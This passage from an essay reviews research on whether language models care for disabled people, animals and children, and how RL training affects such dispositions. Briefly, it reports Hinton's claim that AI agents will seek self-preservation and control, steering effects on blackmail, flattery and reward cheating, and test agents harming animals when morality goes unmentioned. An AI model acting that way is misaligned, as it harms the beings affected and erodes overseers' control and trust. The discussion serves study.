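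People leaned only weakly towards the more able human. Six of the seven models leaned the same way, with averages two to four times as far from the midpoint. Five models also chose the more able chimpanzee over the less able human, while people on average chose the human. In the remaining two dilemmas, where the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, every model answered 4, the midpoint, every time. People again favoured the human, with averages of 1.72 when both had high capacity and 2.08 when both had low capacity.

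None of the three hypotheses predicts this well. Both patients will die without the medicine and can suffer equally, so a model that responded only to need should always answer 4, as Llama 4 Maverick did. A model that had copied people's reactions would have favoured humans over chimpanzees and paid less attention to ability. A model that followed a public ideal of equal human worth would not have chosen the more able of two people. The models may instead have imitated philosophical writing about animals, where a common question is whether species matters once mental ability is equal. The researchers assume that the training data included the surveys they used.

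They also warn that the dilemmas drew attention to cognitive capacity, and that a model might give similar weight to an irrelevant attribute if the prompt emphasized it. The objection is serious because capacity was the only stated difference between the two humans. It can't be the whole explanation, because people answering the same dilemmas showed a much weaker preference, and the scale let the models express no preference. But models may be more prone than people to treat any stated difference as a reason to favor one patient. Researchers could test this by giving the two patients different blood types that don't affect their treatment.

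The dilemmas describe cognitive capacity, which most disabilities do not reduce. A model might favour the patient with "high capacity" but refuse to choose between a man with Down's syndrome and his brother, because choosing between the brothers resembles the discrimination that developers train assistants to avoid.

In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Yan and Zhu (2025) gave nine models four dilemmas: offering a lift on a snowy night, rescuing someone at sea, throwing someone out of a sinking hot-air balloon, and choosing whom to hit with a car whose brakes have failed. The people in each dilemma differed in one or two of seven attributes, including whether they were disabled, and the models gave 50,400 answers. Open models more often favoured marginalised groups, while closed models tended to favour mainstream groups when choosing whom to protect.

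That finding covers all the attributes together, so it does not establish how the models treated disabled people. The word "disabled" can also imply greater danger, since some disabled people would find it harder to stay afloat. A model that chooses the disabled swimmer could therefore be responding to need. To show any other reason for the choice, researchers would have to specify in the scenario that both people swim equally well.

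A model can also disadvantage disabled people by judging people on their usefulness. Neuman and colleagues asked eight models which of nine people to leave behind when a lifeboat could hold only eight. Four models chose an artist, three an elderly grandmother and one a sailor, mostly because they rated someone else as more useful for survival. The researchers note that such judgements can reflect assumptions about age and disability. They did not vary disability, so the study does not measure this risk.

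### Pity and respect

Concern for disabled people can take the form of pity. The stereotype content model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues published in 2002, describes stereotypes of social groups by whether people think the group's members mean well (warmth) and whether they think them capable (competence). People tend to admire groups they see as warm and competent, and to envy those they see as competent but cold. They tend to pity groups they see as warm but incompetent, which is how disabled people are often stereotyped.

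Babies also seem warm and incapable. A model could therefore learn to write about disabled adults somewhat as it writes about children, through words such as "helpless" and "innocent", even if nothing in the text describes a baby-like face.

Disability-rights advocates object that pity, though it may move someone to help, treats the disabled person as inferior and makes the help depend on the helper's feelings. A right to an accessible workplace, by contrast, does not depend on the employer's pity. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) applies this view in a rubric for grading models' answers. The best answers treat disabled people as authorities on their own experience and access as an entitlement, while answers that present accommodations as a burden are penalised.

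In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) tested whether models recognise ableism, meaning prejudice or discrimination against disabled people. They collected 175 ableist comments and 25 others, mostly from social media. Four models, 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people scored the comments from 1 to 10 for ableism and for toxicity, which roughly means rudeness or disrespect strong enough to drive people out of a discussion.

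| Respondent | Ableism of ableist comments | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 7.07 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 6.01 | 2.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 6.50 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 6.28 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 6.91 | 3.21 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 5.32 | 1.78 |

Disabled people gave the comments almost the same scores for ableism and toxicity. Claude and GPT-4 scored the comments as more ableist but less toxic than disabled people did. Models similarly classified statements about animals as speciesist but not wrong.

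Disabled people and the models disagreed most sharply on some of the compliments. Disabled people gave an average toxicity score of 9.67 to a comment calling autism a gift that makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. They gave 8.40 to a comment praising a blind person's fashion sense, while Gemini gave it 2.60. Each comment had only six or seven human ratings on average, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But the models also rated the subtly ableist comments, taken together, as less toxic than disabled people did. Their ratings of openly hostile comments did not differ significantly from those of disabled people.

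The researchers then asked 40 more disabled people to assess the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. Participants found many of the explanations generic, clinical and condescending, and some wanted more warmth. Wanting warmth is compatible with objecting to pity. One disabled participant wrote that most disabled people "do not want pity" for everyday things such as shopping for groceries. The participants wanted explanations that showed an understanding of disabled people's lives and taught the commenter something.

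A later study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), reached a more favourable result. It compared GPT-4o's comments on ableist language with those of trained members of the disability community. Disabled participants agreed equally with both. They preferred the model's comments for their consistency and accessible style, though they valued the emotional depth of the human ones. A clear explanation is some evidence that a model has learned the public ideal, but not that the model applies it.

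Models may also recognise the vocabulary of disability better than the attitude behind it. *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found that four models could identify language about autism but often missed its offensive connotations, because they tended to rely on keywords. This reliance could explain why Claude and Llama scored a comment as fairly ableist when its author was objecting to a slur against people with dwarfism.

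### Job candidates and people seeking advice

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined what models write about disabled people without being asked about prejudice. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, wrote conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. Of the 47 candidate profiles, one gave no identity and the others described the candidate as blind, autistic or having cerebral palsy, often with a gender, nationality or caste as well. Each model wrote five conversations for each profile and job, for a total of 2,820.

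The researchers looked for eight patterns, including infantilisation, ability saviourism and "inspiration porn". Infantilisation means portraying the candidate as less capable or independent because of a disability. Ability saviourism means assuming the candidate needs help and offering it unasked. "Inspiration porn" means admiring the candidate for being disabled rather than for any qualification. At least one of the eight patterns appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about the candidate with no stated identity. Several patterns associated with pity appeared in almost all conversations about disabled candidates, and infantilisation appeared in every such conversation from Llama 3.1 8B.

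The difference is large, but the definitions are broad. Asking how a blind teacher would monitor pupils counted as infantilisation, and suggesting assistive technology counted as saviourism, although an employer may have a legal duty to discuss such support. GPT-5 labelled most of the conversations, after the researchers checked its labels against human annotators' labels. The baseline was only 60 conversations, so the reported increases of up to 58 times are unstable. A pattern found in one baseline conversation and 97% of the others would produce an increase of that size.

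The prompt also made identity prominent and asked for dialogue between managers. The conversations may therefore reflect how managers talk in the text a model learned from, and not necessarily how the model would advise an employer. The main results also concern the wording of the conversations, not how often the disabled candidate got the job, and a model might describe a candidate respectfully but still reject him.

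Protective stereotypes also appear when the disabled person is the user. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) asked six models for advice on everyday choices, such as whether a tired employee should join colleagues for drinks. They based the scenarios on 12 stereotypes of autistic people and generated 345,000 responses. They first checked that the advice changed when users said they had the stereotyped trait or its opposite. Then they tested whether mentioning autism alone moved the advice in the same direction as the stereotyped trait.

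When users mentioned autism, most of the models more often advised them to avoid social events, confrontations, new experiences and romantic relationships. This advice matched four stereotypes: that autistic people are introverted, dangerous, obsessive and uninterested in romance. Some of the 11 autistic people the researchers interviewed found the advice supportive. Others found it infantilising and worried that it would keep vulnerable people from meeting their social needs.

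A carer who knows that a friend finds parties exhausting may be right to suggest staying at home. The models were told only that the user was autistic and, in the drinks scenario, tired. Their advice resembles concern, but caring for another adult often requires restraint, and the advice instead replaces the user's own goals with a general belief about autistic people.

### Protective language and priority

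These studies measure protective language and priority. Protective language includes sympathy, offers of help and advice to avoid risk. Priority means favoring someone when allocating a scarce resource, such as medicine or places in a lifeboat. A model can advise an autistic user to stay home for safety and still give the last dose of medicine to a patient it rates as more able.

Post-training, the training that follows next-token prediction, can change a model's language without changing its priorities. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether to attend first to a person or animal at little risk or to an object about to be damaged. Base versions of Qwen3.5 often chose the living being, and post-training did not reliably reduce this preference. But among matched choices in favour of the living being, the share that cited a general principle,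 such as putting people before property, rose from 44% to 83% after post-training. The scenarios did not compare disabled and non-disabled people, but the results show that researchers cannot infer a change in priorities from more protective explanations.

How often models answer questions doesn't show how much priority they give disabled people either. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that mentioning any of nine types of disability barely changed how often models answered, once the researchers excluded an outlier. But the models could have answered just as often and still given worse advice when a disability was mentioned.

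No published audit appears to have measured both protective language and priority for disabled people in the same models while holding need constant. Researchers could describe two patients with pneumonia, one of whom uses a wheelchair, and state that they have the same chance of recovery and the same life expectancy. The model could give the only available bed to either patient or draw lots. In separate conversations, each patient would ask the same model whether to accept a job abroad. If the model drew lots for the bed but advised only the wheelchair user to turn down the job, that would suggest it had learned equal priority along with a protective stereotype. If it also gave the wheelchair user the bed, the protective response would extend to priority even though both patients had the same need.

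## Whether a learned pattern can guide action without an evolved drive

Kind language is weak evidence that concern guides what a model does. In humans, much of the link between a cue and an action depends on drives, which are innate mechanisms that make some things pleasant or unpleasant regardless of what a person has learned about them. A mother duck's drive to protect her ducklings leads her to confront a human who comes too close, but because she doesn't understand drains, she may lead the ducklings over a grating that they fall through. A language model can explain why the grating is dangerous, but people who write about AI safety disagree about whether the model has, or needs, anything that would make it act on that knowledge.

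### The argument that text is enough

One side holds that a model learns the whole behaviour from text and then needs only tuning. On this view, a model trained to predict human writing has learned how parents notice trouble, comfort a child and refuse a dangerous request. If a developer then tells the model that it loves all humans and wants to protect them as a parent would, it will respond in that character.

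When a prompt makes a language model act as a caring character, the motive may belong to the person who wrote the prompt and not to the model, because that person chose the character and could have called up a negligent parent instead. A defender of the view that a learned pattern can guide action can answer that later training makes a kind character the default, with no special prompt. Researchers can test this claim because it is about behaviour.

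A bolder version of the argument is that written morality is better than instinct. For most of history, people saw the suffering slavery caused and did not object. Concern for distant strangers owes a great deal to written arguments that readers came to find compelling. A model that learns from writing might therefore acquire people's considered morality, with less of their instinct to favour a cute face.

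Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces social behaviour, argues that moral arguments persuade people because they draw on innate reactions such as compassion and indignation. Nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves, because no innate reaction makes people care about it. Xenophobia also draws on innate reactions, and it is just as well represented in writing.

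Byrnes's reply explains why people accepted the arguments, but a model may be able to copy their conclusions without sharing the reactions. This difference should matter most in situations nobody has written about, because a person can imagine the situation and notice how it feels, while a model has to extend what it learned from other cases. People are not reliable guides to new situations either, since an ancient Egyptian, for example, would probably think modern morality had gone badly wrong.

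### Knowledge without a motive

Byrnes begins by distinguishing having a concept from valuing it. A model trained on human writing will learn what "human flourishing" means, since people use the phrase, but something further has to make the model want humans to flourish. He thinks that even GPT-3 probably represented other people's preferences much better than a toddler does. But toddlers do help people. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes research by the psychologist Felix Warneken in which eighteen-month-olds spontaneously helped an adult who was reaching for something or trying to open a door with full hands, years before they could pass a standard test of understanding what other people believe.

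People and models also absorb culture differently. Byrnes holds that people take on the habits and tastes of those they admire because innate drives make them want to. A girl whose favourite aunt rescues greyhounds may come to want to rescue them herself. A model trained on the aunt's diary gets better at predicting the diary, but its training doesn't reward it when a greyhound is safe. Byrnes thinks any mind is indifferent by default, so concern needs an explanation.

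But when a language model chooses the next step of a task, its prediction of what a caring assistant would do can become what it does. Byrnes largely accepts this for current systems. He considers today's language models basically fine, mostly because they imitate human writing. He worries about later systems in which reinforcement learning outweighs imitation, or which do not imitate people at all. His argument is therefore compatible with a current model that behaves kindly.

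### What infant care adds

Byrnes also thinks the instincts specific to infant care are few and simple. A crying baby is mildly unpleasant to hear, a happy one is pleasant to look at, one's own baby smells good, and breastfeeding relieves discomfort. He attributes most other parental behavior to cultural norms and a general capacity to care about other people, which cultures direct towards children to different degrees.

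People who want to recreate a parental "caring drive" in AI point out that parents look after children for decades, accept a child's distress now for the sake of later happiness, and refuse bargains that would hurt the child. Byrnes answers that some of this may be self-interested, since a successful child can bring a family status or support it in old age. Testing this would require changing who holds power over whom and seeing whether the care continued.

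If Byrnes is right about infants, text records most of parenting. The smell of a baby's head is hard to describe, but whole websites give advice about fevers, bedtimes and busy roads. A model could learn nearly all of this and still lack the drive that makes a parent act on it. A child's cry bothers an adult who is cooking dinner until somebody responds. As far as anyone knows, a model sorting invoices feels no such pressure, so it would need a learned substitute. We should therefore expect models to do well when a question is plainly about care and worse when the need is a detail in some other task.

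### Whether kindness depends on being human

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, is more pessimistic. In his 2022 essay *Niceness is unnatural*, he responds to people who hope that the right training would lead an AI to adopt kindness as a core goal, much as humans did.

He first argues that kindness helped human ancestors form alliances, but a reputation for honesty could have done the same. An AI might therefore learn to be a dependable partner without caring about anyone. This is a strong objection to plans to reward cooperation in the hope of producing kindness. It is weaker when a model learns from text, because the text describes kindness itself as well as the benefits of being thought kind.

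Soares then points out that human kindness involves many details, such as how long patience lasts, how far to adopt another person's aims and which kinds of cheating end a friendship. A different mind would probably fill in these details differently. A reply posted under *Niceness is unnatural* accepts that evolution produced them by accident, but argues that whatever those accidents contributed is now part of the design of human minds, so engineers could copy that design without repeating its evolutionary history. Novels and advice columns also record many of the details, though a model could still get the unrecorded ones wrong.

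Soares next suggests that people may use the same mental machinery to model themselves and others, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI with separate machinery might understand pain without having anything that plays the role pain plays in us. Soares offers this as an example of how an AI's design could matter, and does not claim to know how empathy works. Learning from human writing does little to answer his point, because predicting text does not obviously require a model to use the same machinery for itself and the people it describes.

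Finally, he argues that kindness may not survive reflection. Suppose an AI notices that it cares about a smiling person in front of its camera but not about people far away. It could resolve the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by discarding the concern. A model with a salience bias would face the same choice. In Raiyan's donation experiments, telling models to reason about total welfare closed the gap between identified and statistical victims, while teaching them about the bias widened it. These results show that whether an attempted correction reduces or increases the bias can depend on how someone prompts the model, though neither case resembles an AI revising its own goals.

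### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, brought the idea of an artificial caring drive to a wide audience. He told a conference in Las Vegas that any smart AI agent would soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He also argued that efforts to keep such machines permanently subservient would fail (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He wanted developers to give AI maternal instincts because the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

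In response to the worry that an AI might remove its maternal instinct, Hinton said that most AI mothers would not want to, because they would not want us to die. Soares's argument about reflection suggests otherwise. Hinton's answer works if the AI already values people for their own sake, but fails if its concern is a habit that it would give up after thinking about it. According to Entrepreneur, Hinton also said that he did not know how to build such instincts. He still preferred AI mothers to AI assistants because, he said, you can't fire your mother as you can an assistant (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

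Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, called the proposal a simplified version of his own. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his plan to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy, with many simpler ones such as not running people over. LeCun compares them to animal instincts. Unlike inherited concern, they would be designed into the system and would not depend on what people had written. But empathy is much harder to specify than a rule against running people over, and comparing it to an instinct does not explain how to specify it.

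Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on machine vision, rejected the framing and, according to zhangxinyue (2025), wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is strong because a good mother often overrules her baby, and Christian observes that caring for children often means denying what they ask for. Autistic adults who received overprotective advice from models found some of it infantilising. A superintelligent system that treated every adult as a baby could be overprotective in the same way, with far more power.

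Hinton's analogy also depends on the baby's cues, since a baby controls its mother largely by crying and smiling. If Byrnes is right that these cues act on simple instincts, copying those instincts into a machine would reproduce the urge to respond but little of the judgement that makes a good parent. Text supplies much more of that judgement, but it is unclear whether anything a model learns from text can prompt it to respond as the urge does.

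### Emotion concepts inside a model

Some evidence comes from inside a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found internal representations of emotion concepts. A model's state at any point in a text is a long list of numbers. Researchers can compare the states that go with one emotion with those that go with others, and treat the difference as a direction, v. They can then push the model along it while it works:

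h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original state, h′ is the altered one, and α sets the strength of the change. Altering the state this way is called steering. If steering changes the model's behaviour, the direction has a causal effect and is more than a by-product of the text.

Anthropic's summary of its work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests why such representations might form. Training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like traits, so the model may naturally develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" direction became active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply. Anthropic also reports that directions for positive emotions were associated with the model's preferences, and that steering along them changed those preferences. According to *Sparse autoencoder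 emotion analysis in Gemma 3 1B*, a forum post about a similar study of a smaller model, Anthropic's researchers also showed effects on blackmail, flattery and cheating to earn a reward.

These results are evidence against a clean division between knowing about emotions and acting on them. A concept that a model needs to understand characters can also influence its choices without an evolved drive, which is roughly what the text-is-enough view requires.

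The evidence about care itself is weaker. The "loving" direction became active around a kind reply, but this alone does not show that the reply depended on it. The model may have been preparing to write warm sentences rather than being moved to help. Steering can also affect a model more strongly than an ordinary conversation would. Sonnet 4.5 had also been trained as an assistant, so the effect may not come from human text. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether these computations can teach us anything about those in brains. A more direct test would weaken the "loving" direction while a model was doing an unrelated task, and measure whether the model did less for an animal or child who needed help.

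### What would count as guidance

A learned pattern guides action if it changes what a model does in situations where a habit of speech alone would not. Christian notes that much care is help that nobody asked for, so a good test leaves the need out of the user's request. The table gives further conditions.

| Sign of guidance | What researchers vary | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The instructions and setting, with the need unchanged | One prompt happened to call up a kind character |
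| Cost | How much of a useful resource the help consumes | Kindness was free |
| Transfer | The kind of being and danger, including unfamiliar ones | The model repeated a common opinion |

Each of these is a matter of degree. People help less when they are in a hurry and respond more to some animals than to others, but we still say that concern guides them. Persistence can also mean that the pattern lasts when developers train the model further, which requires different experiments to test.

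### Booking the bullfight

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* tests whether models notice a harm nobody has mentioned. Ten models acted as travel agents with tools for searching and buying tickets. In one of the 13 scenarios, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville. Two of the seven options involve bullfighting, and the others include flamenco and a tour of the cathedral roof. The researchers swapped prices and ratings, reversed the order of the options, and ran every version three times, for 156 results per model.

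An agent that picked at random would have avoided harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did significantly worse. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 were lowest, at 19%. A separate model checked 3,120 transcripts and found no sign that the agents knew they were being tested.

The researchers wrote each harmful option to be the best match for the request, so an agent that simply gave users what they asked for would choose it most of the time. A model could therefore score below 65% without preferring cruelty. The low scores show that concern for animals seldom outweighed the better match.

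The share of harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points when the instructions described the agent's employer as a company that favours trips good for people, animals and places. The instructions did not rule out any particular activity, so the models already knew enough to recognise harmful ones, but they mostly did not use that knowledge until the prompt made it relevant. The researchers acknowledge that part of the rise may reflect the models simply following the company's stated preference.

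The results also bear on whether models can apply a learned pattern to new situations. Models avoided the harmful option in 83% of bookings for swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but in only 1% for a marine park in Orlando. They avoided it in 45% of bookings for elephant rides in Thailand and 2% for camel rides in Morocco. The researchers used search data, news and Wikipedia to estimate how much of the public discussion of each activity concerned animal welfare. This share correlated with the models' choices at 0.58, while the total amount of welfare discussion correlated more weakly, and not significantly. The estimate is rough because there were only 13 scenarios, and the options differed in other ways. Still, the models seem to be repeating controversies that people have already had more than recognising need in new situations.

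### Paying fuel to spare a pig

In the tractor experiment, the animal is harder to overlook, because the prompt mentions it explicitly and the model has to choose what to do. Models could use the controls, since they almost never hit rocks, and hitting one used up ten units of fuel. Brazilek and colleagues compared instructions that listed morality as one factor in the crew's score with instructions that omitted it.

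| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

This is a clear failure of persistence. Without the reference to morality, DeepSeek considered that it might be meant to avoid animals, found no penalty for hitting a pig and drove on. It had the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge did not determine its choice. About a fifth of detours used no extra fuel, so saving fuel cannot explain all the deaths.

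Even when the instructions mentioned morality, the models' concern for the animals was easily weakened. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over from about 3% to 18%, and the share for Gemini from about 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect. With the extra lines, Gemini more often reasoned like a driver following the rules of a machine. This fits the account of a model as a mixture of authors, since operating instructions make it less likely that the text's author is a conscientious moralist.

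Turning off step-by-step reasoning raised Haiku's rate of not sparing the animal from 4.5% to 94.3%, and GPT-5 mini's from 5.4% to 60.9%, even though the instructions still mentioned morality. In these two models, sparing an animal depended heavily on working out what a moral agent would do. Human cue-driven care is often fast and takes little thought, so this suggests that the models learned a norm rather than copying the human reaction.

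The results on fuel use are more favourable. When the fuel needed for a detour rose from two units to eight, the share of animals that Sonnet 5 drove over roughly doubled, to 38.7%. This is an elasticity of about 0.5, meaning that a 1% rise in the fuel needed goes with a 0.5% rise in deaths. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% of animals at eight units. But no tractor ran out of fuel, and Terra also harvested the most corn, so the models gave up little that they had been told to value by sparing animals. A stricter test would make every detour reduce the harvest.

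The models may also have treated the morality instruction as a scoring rule. When the researchers explicitly told Sonnet 5 and Haiku that the treatment of animals would count towards the score, both drove over fewer than 1% of them. Brazilek and colleagues recognise that a model would behave the same way here whether it spared a pig to score well on morality or because the word "morality" reminded it of the pig's interests. The morality instruction also did not significantly change how much corn the models took from the neighbour's field. The game prompted the models for a decision about each animal but not about theft, so they may have applied their moral knowledge mainly when given an explicit choice.

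### Why judgement and action come apart

A survey question states the moral issue outright, while a travel-booking task mixes it in with prices and opening times, so the model has to detect the issue and then give it more weight than the user's request. Detecting an issue and giving something up for it seem to be separate abilities. Of four models with results on both the travel and tractor tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test.

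The setting also changes which character a model is likely to adopt. A question about bullfighting resembles an ethics discussion, where many writers condemn bullfighting, while a request to a booking service resembles travel writing, where the bullfight is a highlight. Training the assistant to be useful also makes it more inclined to book what the user seems to want.

Both tests concern only animals. Norms about children are much stronger, so a model that books a camel ride without comment might still interrupt its work for a child. Researchers could ask a model to schedule a landlord's repairs in the cheapest order and include a tenant's message saying that a flat with a newborn has had no heating for two days. If the model moved that repair forward at extra cost, without instructions that mentioned values, that would be better evidence that the learned pattern guides action than sympathetic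 advice about babies.

People show a similar gap. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* cites research in which tourists said they cared about animal welfare and then chose attractions that harmed animals. A model that learned from tourists' opinions and holiday reviews could have inherited the inconsistency along with the concern. Nobody can tell whether these models care less than people do or have copied them accurately until someone records what human travel agents book in the same scenarios.

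## What reinforcement learning does to a disposition it does not reward

The travel and tractor experiments tested finished models. Developers continue to train their models with RL, and much of this training rewards working code and correct answers, regardless of how the model responds to an animal or child it encounters during the task. If a model tends to mention an animal's suffering and doing so does not affect its reward, whether the tendency survives depends on what else is rewarded, how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point and how long the training lasts.

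### The objective and its optimum

In RL from human preferences, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model produces an output y, π(y) the probability that the trained model produces it, and r(y) its reward. Training tries to maximise

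J = E[r(y)] − β × D(π, π₀)

The first term is the average reward of the trained model's outputs. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The penalty is zero when the trained model and the starting model behave identically, and it grows as the trained model becomes more likely to produce outputs that the starting model rarely produced. The number β sets the penalty's strength.

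Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot raise J, so r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) must be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives the formula. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole sequences of states, so it also applies to a model that carries out a task in many steps.

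Korbak and his co-authors interpret the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this view, any concern the model inherited from human text is part of the prior, and RL scales each output's original probability up or down according to its reward. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best model would produce only the highest-reward outputs, however rare they were at the start.

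### A worked example

In this invented example, a model writes plans for moving pigs between barns. It mentions the animals' suffering with probability 0.6, and a plan that omits it earns 1 more point. The formula becomes simpler if we compare the two kinds of plan, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, do for any two outputs:

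new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β)

The old odds of a mention are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. With β = 0.5, we multiply them by exp(−2), or about 0.135. The new odds are about 0.20, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.17. With β = 0.1, we multiply by exp(−10), and the probability falls below 0.0001. If both kinds of plan earn the same reward, the probability stays at 0.6 for any β.

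The penalty explains why some mentions survive when β = 0.5. If a plan earns 1 point when it doesn't mention suffering and 0 when it does, a model that never mentioned suffering would have an average reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.46, for a score of 0.54. A model that did not change would score 0.40. A model that mentioned suffering in 17% of its plans would score 0.63, the highest possible.

These values of β are large by current standards. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, an advantage of 0.1 points multiplies the relative probability of the better output by more than 10⁴³. In the example, a loss of 0.01 points would then suppress mentions as much as a loss of a whole point does when β = 0.1.

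### Training with little or no penalty

Many recent runs leave the penalty out. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes it as optional in RL on checkable tasks. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because the penalty discourages a model from exploring new ways to reason. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trains a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty because its two graphics processors did not have enough memory for both the model in training and a copy of the starting model.

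When β is zero, the objective no longer keeps the model near 0.6. If both kinds of plan earn the same reward, a model that always mentions suffering scores as well as one that never does, so training could shift the rate by accident. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses experiments in which even random rewards improved Qwen-Math models' scores on a mathematics test. Some researchers think the training brought out memorised answers, while others attribute the gains to a bias in how the algorithm limits each update. In either case, a behaviour can change even when the reward carries no information about it.

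Even when β is zero, concern need not disappear as soon as it lowers reward. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, partly because RL on large models is expensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that using an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a set distance. The length of training can therefore matter as much as β.

The training algorithm can also magnify a small cost. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the others:

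A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here A is the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose every plan for the pigs works, but half mention suffering and earn 0.99 because they are slightly longer, while the rest earn 1. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are about −1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if the plans that mentioned suffering had failed and earned 0. If some attempts failed for other reasons, the standard deviation would be much larger and the 0.01 difference would hardly matter. Training may therefore discourage concern most in tasks the model already does well. *Aryabhata 2* omits the division by the standard deviation, which removes this effect.

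A disposition that the model nearly always shows is partly protected from being trained away. If the model mentions suffering in 9,999 of every 10,000 plans, it will almost never leave suffering out during training, so the algorithm will have little chance to reinforce the omission. The formula does not capture this protection because it describes where training would end, however long that took.

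### Behaviour in situations the reward never covered

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training the model on one kind of task can therefore change its behaviour on another.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, beginning with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a style that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned the creatures than to other outputs for the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy style, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt.

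Shared weights may not be the only cause. OpenAI also found the creatures in examples it used for later supervised training, so the model may have learned the habit again from its own earlier outputs. But the case shows that a reward for a general style can promote an incidental detail, which can then appear elsewhere. If a reward for concise farm plans discouraged mentions of suffering, the model might also mention suffering less when a child asks about a hurt hedgehog. A reward for warmth towards upset users could likewise increase the model's concern for animals.

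A penalty for moving away from the original model may not prevent changes to an unrewarded disposition, because developers usually calculate it only on the prompts in the current training run. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss of performance on an earlier task is limited by how far the model's behaviour has moved on that task's prompts. During mathematics training, the usual penalty keeps the model's answers to mathematics problems close to the original ones, but it does not measure changes in what the model would write about an injured dog.

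### How far RL moves a model in practice

Several studies have found that RL changes unrelated abilities less than supervised training does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. RL without an explicit KL penalty improved the model's performance on the new task and hardly changed its scores on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Supervised training improved performance on the new task by a similar amount but substantially lowered the other scores.

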